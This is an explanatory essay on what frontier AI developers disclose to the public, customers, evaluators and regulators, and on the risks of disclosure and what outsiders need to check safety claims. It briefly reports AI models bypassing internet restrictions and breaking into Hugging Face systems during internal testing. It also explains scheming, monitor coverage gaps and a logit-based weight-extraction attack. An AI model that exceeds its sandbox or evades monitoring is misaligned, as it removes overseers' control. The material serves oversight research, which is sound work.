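# How much of a frontier AI model's internals should be disclosed, and to whom

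## What there is to disclose, and who might receive it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, usually run them on servers they control, and sell access over the internet. A customer sends text and gets text back. Within the limits of the law, the company decides who learns how it built the model, what goes on inside the model as it produces an answer, and what the staff found when they tested it.

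*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that most academic work on evaluating AI used models whose parameters, data and methods were open to anyone. Some developers of leading systems now keep most of these details private. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but accept that many details bearing on safety are legitimately confidential. Anyone arguing about disclosure therefore has to say which details they mean and who would receive them.

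### Inside the model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by putting the text so far through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations that the model learns during training. They stay fixed afterward, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. The activations are the intermediate values, which the model computes anew for each input. Researchers who can read them sometimes find signs of things that the model's written output leaves out, such as that it is treating a situation as a test.

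The calculation ends with a raw score, or logit, for every token the model could produce next. Software turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their logarithms, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, so the log-probabilities give a recipient nearly everything the logits contain. An ordinary user sees only the token the software picked. To estimate the 0.09, the user would have to repeat the query many times, and a hundred repetitions would still leave a standard error of about 0.03.

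Testers also want gradients, which measure how much a result would change if one number in the calculation changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train the model, and testers can use them to search for inputs that make it fail.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is ordinary text that anyone could read, but developers often hide or summarise it. It is also an imperfect record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released publicly with the model, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

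A developer holds several versions of each model. Checkpoints are copies saved at various points in training. A helpful-only version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, which matters to testers because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had tested a helpful-only version on automated influence campaigns. The version on sale may also have safety filters, which are separate classifiers that check prompts and answers. Casper and colleagues note that a tester who can only send queries cannot study these filters apart from the model.

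### Around the model

Much of what an outsider might want to know is not in the weights, including the training data, the rules staff used to select it, the source code, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer places before a user's text). Agents, which are models that take actions with software tools, also need scaffolding, the program that gives the model its instructions and carries out its commands. Changing the scaffolding can change what the system can do even when the weights stay the same.

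Developers tend to say little about how they make their models. In its section on data and training, OpenAI's Astra card describes the data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

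Disclosure can also cover the company itself. Brundage and colleagues list many kinds of possible evidence, including internal test results, incident reports, board minutes, approval emails, organisation charts and casual conversations with employees. They also list compute records, which show how much computing power each project used and could reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned.

Logs of internal use should be treated as a separate category, since developers use their newest models inside the company before anyone outside can try them. In 2026, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a consequence of leaving internal systems with little outside scrutiny.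 An evaluator who tests a model only through an external interface learns little about how the company monitors and contains it.

### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues borrowed three terms for levels of access from software testing and added two of their own. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning, which is further training on material the tester chooses. Each of these three levels includes everything the previous one permits.

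Outside-the-box access, one of the terms Casper and colleagues added, covers the material around the model, such as documentation, code, training data and internal findings. It can range from a model card, which is a short public description of a model, to the full record of training and testing. It belongs on a separate scale from access to the model itself. A researcher could hold the weights and trace every activation without knowing which data the developer filtered out. When Casper and colleagues matched evaluation techniques to kinds of access, they found that white-box access alone does not allow an assessment of the training data or the developer's methods, and that outside-the-box access alone allows no tests on the model.

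Researchers disagree about what counts as white-box access, partly over whether testers must possess the model's weights. Casper and colleagues consider testers who can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. They coin the term "de facto white-box" for this access and class it as a very light shade of grey-box. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define white-box access by what the tester can do, and do not list possession of the weights as a requirement.

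Definitions of white-box access also differ on training data. Brundage and colleagues include it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, includes the training procedure and source code but typically not the data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues classify access to the chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box.

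Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, differ most from the rest because they consider an investigator who arrives after something has gone wrong. Their white-box investigator has both the weights and the training data. Their grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but none of the model's internals. They add that real access is often fragmented: an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the system prompt.

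White-box access varies so much that readers learn little from the statement "we gave evaluators white-box access." Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Readers would learn more from a list of permitted operations than from a label such as "white-box."

### The possible recipients

The public receives what a developer publishes, mainly system cards and blog posts, plus the weights if the model is open-weight. Paying users can use the model with its safeguards in place, and some customers get more access after vetting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered on two sets of terms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity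 or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Vetted academic researchers could receive access on similar terms, perhaps to internals that no customer needs.

Contracted evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test a model under an agreement with its developer, often before release. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests. Regulators, who can enforce rules, may need a company's records more than they need its model. Brundage and colleagues propose that full audit reports go to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with redacted or summarised versions for everyone else. At present, a regulator may start an investigation with little information. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat an outside regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the company's cooperation to see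 anything beyond inputs and outputs.

Competitors, criminals and hostile states can read anything a developer discloses to the public, though no developer intends it for them. Private disclosures may reach competitors too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues raise the risk that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives a reason for developers' caution: stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving aside limits on resources.

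### How much is "how much"?

A developer can disclose a lot in one respect and little in another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish the depth of access to the model, the information provided with that access, and the time allowed. They combine the first two into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The right to publish also needs separate treatment, because an evaluator may learn a lot but be free to report little of it.

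A developer can share a lot of information about a model while giving limited access to the model itself, as Anthropic did for METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning, and there is no record of access to internals. It also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR based its assessment primarily on this information, along with background from earlier work, and used its own tests as a complement.

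The time allowed was 10 business days, the same as METR (2026) had to test Claude Opus 5.5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They also report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Short access mostly limits evaluators to tests they already have, because designing a new test or repairing a failed one takes longer.

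METR drafted the published summary of the Mythos 5.1 work, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. The same terms applied to the summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which METR (2026) referred readers to a separate assessment based on "much more internal information". Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe options ranging from publishing nothing, through a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary or a detailed report. They favour the detailed report, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive material.

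A developer can disclose the same item to an outsider in more or less detail. It might support its internal test results with an attestation (a formal statement that some fact is true), a description of its methods, or complete reports and transcripts. The difference can be larger for activations. To measure how often Claude Mythos 5.2 treats a situation as a test, Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals and a judge that scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The public received a percentage. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers cannot work that out without the transcripts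 or the readings.

The table sets some of these items against some of the recipients, with examples from 2025 and 2026.

| Item | The public | Customers | Contracted evaluators | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running model | | Fable 5.2 for all users; Mythos 5.2 for verified organisations | 10 business days before release (METR, Mythos 5.1) | Under a week before release (UK institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
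| Chain of thought | Selected examples in the Astra card | | Visible during tests (METR, Mythos 5.1) | |
| Activations | One percentage drawn from them (Mythos 5.2) | | | |
| Training data | One sentence in the Astra card's section on data | | | |
| Internal test results | Those the developer puts in a system card | | 212 benchmark scores (METR, Mythos 5.1) | |
| Weights | Open-weight models only | | | |

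Some developers may agree in private contracts to disclosures that others rule out, so a blank cell does not mean that every developer refuses. The stakes also differ between cells. A competitor would gain far more from the model's weights than from the minutes of a safety meeting, while a regulator checking whether a company followed its own rules might well prefer the minutes.

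## What disclosure can give away

When a developer calls a disclosure risky, it may mean that someone given access could misuse the model, that a thief could obtain the weights, that a competitor could copy the model's abilities, or that people could learn where the safeguards are weak and get past them. These harms come from different disclosures, and some harms are much easier to undo than others.

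| Harm | Disclosures that can cause it | Who gains | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a recipient | A running model with fewer safeguards, such as a helpful-only version | A malicious recipient, or someone who steals the recipient's login | It can end access, but not recall answers |
| Theft of the weights | A copy of the weights, or details of how the company protects them | States, criminals and competitors | No, once a copy is out |
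| Copying of abilities | Answers, reasoning text, log-probabilities, training methods | Competitors | It can cut off the supply, but the copy remains |
| Exposure of weak safeguards | Working bypasses, access to safety filters, detailed test reports | Anyone who wants to misuse the model | No, but a fix can make the information useless |

One harm can also lead to another. For example, an attacker might start with a stolen login and eventually gain access to the model's weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe this in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, their Google-supported study of these risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They warn that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples do not necessarily involve evaluators.

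### Misuse and weak safeguards

A helpful-only model would be as useful to criminals as to testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can log what the evaluator asks and switch off access.

The risk also depends on how well an honest evaluator protects its login. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to extract large amounts of customer data. Hurel and colleagues use the case to show how attackers can get in through a trusted third party. An evaluator with special access to an unreleased model could be a similar target.

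Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn how to bypass them. The developer cannot take that knowledge back, but it can fix the weakness, so it has a good reason to delay publication until the fix is in place. After that, the reason is weaker, unless the fix blocks only the example the evaluator reported.

Attackers can also compare safeguards without help from evaluators. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how Zhipu (Z.ai), a Chinese developer, tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable. It gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

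### Theft of the weights

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

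Copying a model is easy once someone has the files. The largest version of LLaMA had about 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. Meta had no practical way to find and delete every copy.

A 2024 study from RAND, a US research organisation, is the usual reference on protecting weights. Hurel and colleagues cite this study, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo and colleagues, for its dozens of possible attacks. It also sets out five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop:

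- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: most standard operations by the world's leading cyber organisations, such as those of major states.
- Level 5: most of the top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations.

These levels matter for disclosure because weights are only as secure as the least secure place that holds them. If a developer at level 3 sends a copy to a laboratory at level 1, a criminal group can attack the laboratory instead. But most outside testing does not require a copy, because evaluators can run many of the same operations through a controlled interface.

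### What log-probabilities revealed in 2024

Some disclosures that look harmless reveal part of a model's internals. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) with OpenAI models then available to paying customers. They used only the API, the interface that lets a customer's software query a model.

Just before a language model produces its logits, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension. The final layer is a matrix, *W*, that turns the hidden vector, *g*, into a list of logits, *z*, with one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

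*z* = *Wg*

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the hidden dimension is 4,096. *W* then has 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Each list of logits contains 100,000 numbers, but the model calculates them all from 4,096 numbers.

Now suppose an attacker sends 5,000 different prompts and places the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix, *Q*. If *H* is the matrix of the 5,000 hidden vectors, which the attacker never sees, then:

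*Q* = *WH*

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor. *W* has only 4,096 columns, so the rank of *Q* is at most 4,096, even though *Q* has 5,000 columns. If *W* and *H* both have the highest rank possible, which is very likely in practice, the rank of *Q* is exactly 4,096, and the attacker learns the hidden dimension by counting the independent columns of *Q*.

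Computers round numbers, so the count is never this exact. Carlini and colleagues instead calculated singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. In this example, an attacker would find 4,096 sizeable values and 904 close to zero.

The same calculation also recovers *W*, but multiplied by an unknown 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Nobody can work out the original *W* from logits alone, because a model with *W* multiplied by an invertible matrix and its hidden vectors multiplied by the inverse would produce identical logits.

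Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let customers add a "logit bias" to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. With this bias, the researchers could push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and calculate the differences between the original logits. Reconstructing one full vector in the example above would take 25,000 queries. Finding only the hidden dimension takes far fewer because it requires logits for only slightly more than 4,096 tokens.

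The attack recovered the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for about $4 and $12, and showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the hidden dimensions of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost about $200 and $800. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting these two models' final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to protect the weights.

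OpenAI had approved the experiments in advance and confirmed that the sizes were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo figures. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the gpt-3.5-turbo size at about 4,096 for less than $1,000 in queries, so OpenAI protected very little by keeping its figure private.

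OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The restrictions also limited customers who had legitimate uses for logit bias, such as keeping a model's output within a required format. The weights outside the final layer stayed secret, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract them. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer.

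Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite this attack as a reason for caution about giving evaluators log-probabilities. Their warning is fair, because two ordinary settings can reveal more together than either does alone. But a competitor would gain little from knowing one model's width. The leak also had a use in oversight, since Finlayson and colleagues showed that customers could use the same property to detect some changes a provider had made to its model.

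### How distillation works

Distillation can copy far more of what makes a model valuable, and it requires no access to the internals. A developer collects prompts that exercise the abilities it wants to copy, such as writing software, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), and saves the answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to produce those answers.

During training, the student receives a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher produced, which is about 2.30 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Training changes the student's weights to reduce this penalty. Over many examples, the student learns patterns that also help with prompts outside the collection. If the API returns log-probabilities,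 the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens.

The copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek used Claude this way.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil someone else's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

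### Copying through customer accounts

In January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, might have distilled its models. Anthropic published more detailed accusations in 2026. Its February report attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven companies and gave these counts for five of them:

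| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

These numbers measure traffic, which is a poor guide to how much a company learned. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over one ten-day period, but most of them were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. The reporting periods also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the companies by how much they copied.

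In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies, called distillation the core of their development strategy, and said that copying saves them considerable time and money. But some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model was on sale until later in 2025.

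China's commerce ministry says the US accusations have no basis in fact or law, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and points out that distillation is common in the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying Claude transcripts to use for training. He is right that distillation is common, but that does not address the alleged use of fake accounts.

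Anthropic said in September that every copying campaign it had found since February targeted models available to the general public. It had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected users could access. The documented copying therefore happened through commercial access to the models, and none of these reports links it to an evaluator.

### Why developers hide chains of thought

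A student model can learn more from a chain of thought than from a final answer alone, because the chain of thought also shows the steps in between. The campaigns Anthropic described often targeted reasoning text. Alibaba prompted Claude to write out its reasoning before answering and saved the results as training data.

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and says this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. The API also returns an encrypted reference that lets Claude continue from its earlier reasoning later in a conversation without showing the text to the customer. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make Claude turn these references back into readable reasoning. It has since added further restrictions.

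This protection means customers can no longer read the full reasoning behind an answer. A developer can still show it to selected evaluators, as Anthropic did when METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1. Fear of distillation is a much weaker reason to hide raw reasoning from a small group of known evaluators under contract than from millions of anonymous users.

### How much ability does distillation transfer?

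Several experiments from 2026 suggest that hiding the reasoning slows distillation without stopping it. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model that shows its answers but not its reasoning. A separate model wrote plausible reasoning for each answer. A student model trained on both the answers and the invented reasoning scored 8.93 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than an otherwise identical student trained on the answers alone. On MATH-500, a harder test, the difference was 6.40 points.

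This result supports the decision to hide reasoning text, which clearly helped the student. But the copier could make a useful substitute without seeing the original. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, small students trained on expanded summaries performed about as well as students trained on full reasoning.

Some researchers have tried to alter a teacher model's output so that people can still use it but student models learn less from it. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Distillation Game* that tests of these defences usually assume a copier who gives every example equal weight. A smarter copier would estimate how much each example helps the student and concentrate on the most helpful ones. In their method, an example's weight is proportional to *e* to the power *ηv*, where *v* is its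 estimated value and *η* controls how selective the copier is. If *η* is 1, an example with a value of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a value of 0.

Against the strongest existing defences, this selective student was roughly 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than a student that treated all examples alike. The copier only had to make better use of the data it had already collected, without any new queries. Allouah and colleagues also found that students gained some ability from the reasoning summaries of commercial frontier models.

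These academic experiments mostly used mathematics problems and fairly small student models. They do not show how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures.

Comparisons between countries also do not isolate the effect of distillation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a US think tank, uses an index of model performance from the research group Epoch AI. On that index, the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark scores cannot separate these from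 the effects of distillation. The evidence supports the claim that distillation helps, perhaps a lot, but is not enough to estimate precisely how much.

### Knowledge that evaluators carry

A competitor could also learn how a developer trained its model and build something similar without copying any outputs. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction. Their examples include the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres.

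Evaluators could pass on this sort of knowledge without stealing anything. An evaluator might learn from one company that a certain training method failed, then reveal this at another company by asking a question. Such tacit knowledge is hard to control because it stays in evaluators' heads after they return documents and delete files.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, including confidentiality agreements, separation of duties, and access limited to the information each person needs. But a team that works with only one client may miss problems that people who have tested several companies' models would spot. Developers also risk leaks from their own staff, who know far more about training than a visiting evaluator and can leave for a competitor.

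### When does added risk justify secrecy?

The risk a disclosure adds depends on what adversaries could get without it. If a hostile state has a 60% chance of obtaining something without the disclosure and a 65% chance with it, the disclosure adds five percentage points to that chance. A common argument for secrecy is that disclosure would add risk, but this leaves out the chance that adversaries would get the information anyway.

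By this measure, showing an evaluator the reasoning from a few thousand test questions adds little to the risk of distillation when competitors are already collecting millions of exchanges. Sharing the weights or a helpful-only version of a new frontier model could add a great deal of risk, because adversaries may have no comparable model. For older models, the added risk may depend on which open-weight alternatives exist. Carlini and colleagues similarly justified publishing their attack on the grounds that the vulnerability existed whether or not they reported it and that others were likely to find it.

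Judging each disclosure separately can miss a serious leak, because many small disclosures could combine into one, as log-probabilities and logit bias did. A developer should therefore consider what a recipient could do with everything it has, including material from public sources.

Anyone who argues that disclosure would cause harm also has to say who would be harmed. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, quoted by Carlini and colleagues, gives both "the competitive landscape" and "safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for secrecy. One way to separate the two is to imagine that the developer had no competitors. Publishing a working bypass for a biological weapons filter would still endanger the public, but publishing the model's hidden dimension probably would not.

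Commercial secrets can also deserve protection, but usually only from competitors. An agreement with an evaluator that does not build models can protect most of their value. It is harder to justify withholding the same material on commercial grounds from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

Copying a model can be a safety problem as well as a commercial loss. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and reports that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities even when few of the copied exchanges concern biology or cybersecurity. If that is right, copying by a careless developer puts the public at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in persuading governments to treat copying by its competitors as a security threat. Its argument may still be right, but that interest is a good reason to ask for the data behind it. The argument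 applies most strongly to the public product, since that is where the copying has taken place.

Finally, attempts to withhold information can damage outside testing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Like distillers, independent safety researchers send large numbers of similar prompts, sometimes from new accounts. If a developer mistook their work for distillation, the researchers could unknowingly publish results about a deliberately degraded model.

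## What an outsider must know to check a safety claim

Whether a disclosure is worth its risks depends on what the recipient can do with it. For safety, the main use is to check the developer's claims. Oversight is meaningful when an outsider can confirm or refute a specific claim and the result can affect a decision, such as whether to release a model or keep training it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research likewise wants evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and warns that their work may achieve little if the findings have little influence.

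Transparency means that information is available, and accountability means that someone has to answer for what happened. Either can exist without meaningful oversight. A developer could publish hundreds of pages of test results without giving readers a way to check whether staff ran the tests as described. A court could make a company pay for a disaster that no outsider could have prevented.

Measuring is also different from checking a claim. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or company. An evaluator can produce many measurements without establishing whether any of the developer's claims are true, so it helps to start with the claim and work out what evidence would be needed to check it. The next four subsections each do this for a claim that developers commonly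 make or imply.

### The model cannot seriously help with a biological weapon

Nobody can test this claim directly, since that would mean trying to build a weapon. Testers instead use safer substitute tasks, such as questions about laboratory methods, and draw conclusions from the results. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind this inference: the developer has considered every important way the model could cause harm, the substitute tasks are a good guide to the real ones, and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. They want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions, though they think developers cannot currently justify many of them well.

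An outsider needs to know what kind of attacker the developer assumed, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and how hard its testers tried. The outsider also needs a helpful-only version of the model. Fine-tuning access would help too, since brief extra training can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

Even good tests leave some doubt. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 1,000 attempts by users would produce about 30 successes on average. This calculation covers only one task and one way of prompting.

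Developers have good reason to keep some of this evidence from the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. A few vetted specialists could check a safety claim with much less risk.

### Training did not reward deception

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the scoring is flawed, the model may score higher by misleading the grader than by doing the task. A claim that this did not happen is about the training run, and even if it did happen, the finished model may show no sign of it.

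Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should assess training runs to look for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model would escape detection only if it chose well when to scheme and its reasoning was too obscure for people to predict its behavior in other situations. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be easier to spot during training than in the final model, but says it is very uncertain. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to allow them.

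An evaluator with earlier checkpoints could look for a tendency that appears partway through training and later disappears from view. But this would only show how the model behaves in the evaluator's tests. To find out whether training rewarded the behaviour, the evaluator needs the training tasks, the reward models that scored the attempts, and the rollouts, which are records of the attempts.

The evaluator also needs to know how staff responded to problems. Suppose staff notice alarming statements in the model's chain of thought and train it on examples of nicer reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but Apollo argues that after enough of them the process is hard to distinguish from training directly against the chain of thought. The model may then learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. An evaluator with all the training data but no record of these decisions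 could be falsely confident. Even a complete record might not show whether the chain of thought is still reliable, because researchers have not agreed on how much correction of this kind is too much.

### The company monitors its internal agents

Developers use AI agents for their own engineering and research, and use other AI models to watch those agents. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude models to monitor agents on its own infrastructure. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) describes such monitors as the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. It divides the claim that they work into six smaller claims, including that monitors cover every place where agents run, that they can notice an agent that has gone rogue, and that they are trustworthy.

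An outsider with the full weights of both the agent and its monitor could stage misbehaviour and measure how often the monitor caught it. But they could not tell from the weights whether an engineer had run an agent on a machine with no monitor, or whether anyone reads the alerts. To find out, they would need a list of where agents run, compute records to check it against, the code that sends each agent's actions to the monitor, the logs, and interviews with the staff who handle alerts. An overall coverage figure would not be enough, because a company could monitor 99% of agent activity and miss the agents with the most access.

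Tests of a finished model come too late for some of these problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

### The weights are secure

A claim that a model's weights are "secure" is too vague to check until the developer says which attackers it expects to stop. RAND's five security levels are one way to specify this. An auditor would then need a list of every copy of the weights, the names of the people and programs that can reach each copy, access logs, incident records, and the results of break-in attempts by hired testers.

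A company can protect its public product well but its research systems badly. Brundage and colleagues call this a boundary mismatch, and report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. They also mention customised weights that developers transfer to customer-controlled data centres. An auditor who visited only the developer's own buildings would miss these. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of security, because copying a file leaves the original in place and can go unnoticed.

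Examining a model's weights tells an auditor almost nothing about whether they are secure, and giving the auditor a copy creates another one to protect.

| Claim | Main evidence | A finding that would refute it | Could someone with only the final weights check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot seriously help with a biological weapon | Attack scenarios, test tasks, a helpful-only version | The model supplies a difficult step that the tester could not have managed alone | Largely, with the right tasks and expertise |
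| Training did not reward deception | Checkpoints, reward models, rollouts, records of staff decisions | A grader gave high scores to attempts that misled it | No |
| The company monitors its internal agents | Logs, code, compute records, staff interviews | An agent ran without a monitor | No |
| The weights are secure against a named type of attacker | List of copies, access logs, break-in tests | Hired testers with that attacker's skills obtained a copy | No |

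### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this approach to whether models ever try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. Apollo lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
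2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Subversive reasoning would not go undetected.

To check the claim about training, an outsider needs the checkpoints, data and decision records described above. For the claim about the model's tendencies, Apollo prefers to query checkpoints itself and read their raw chains of thought. A developer could instead run a fixed set of Apollo's tests and return the results, but then Apollo could not follow up on strange results. The claim about internal use depends on how well the monitors work and how much they cover. The claim about detection holds only if the model's reasoning remains readable, so the evaluator has to see the reasoning and know whether training put pressure on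 it.

These claims depend on one another. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion, and then finds nothing in the logs. If the monitors would have caught an attempt 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If they would have caught it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%:

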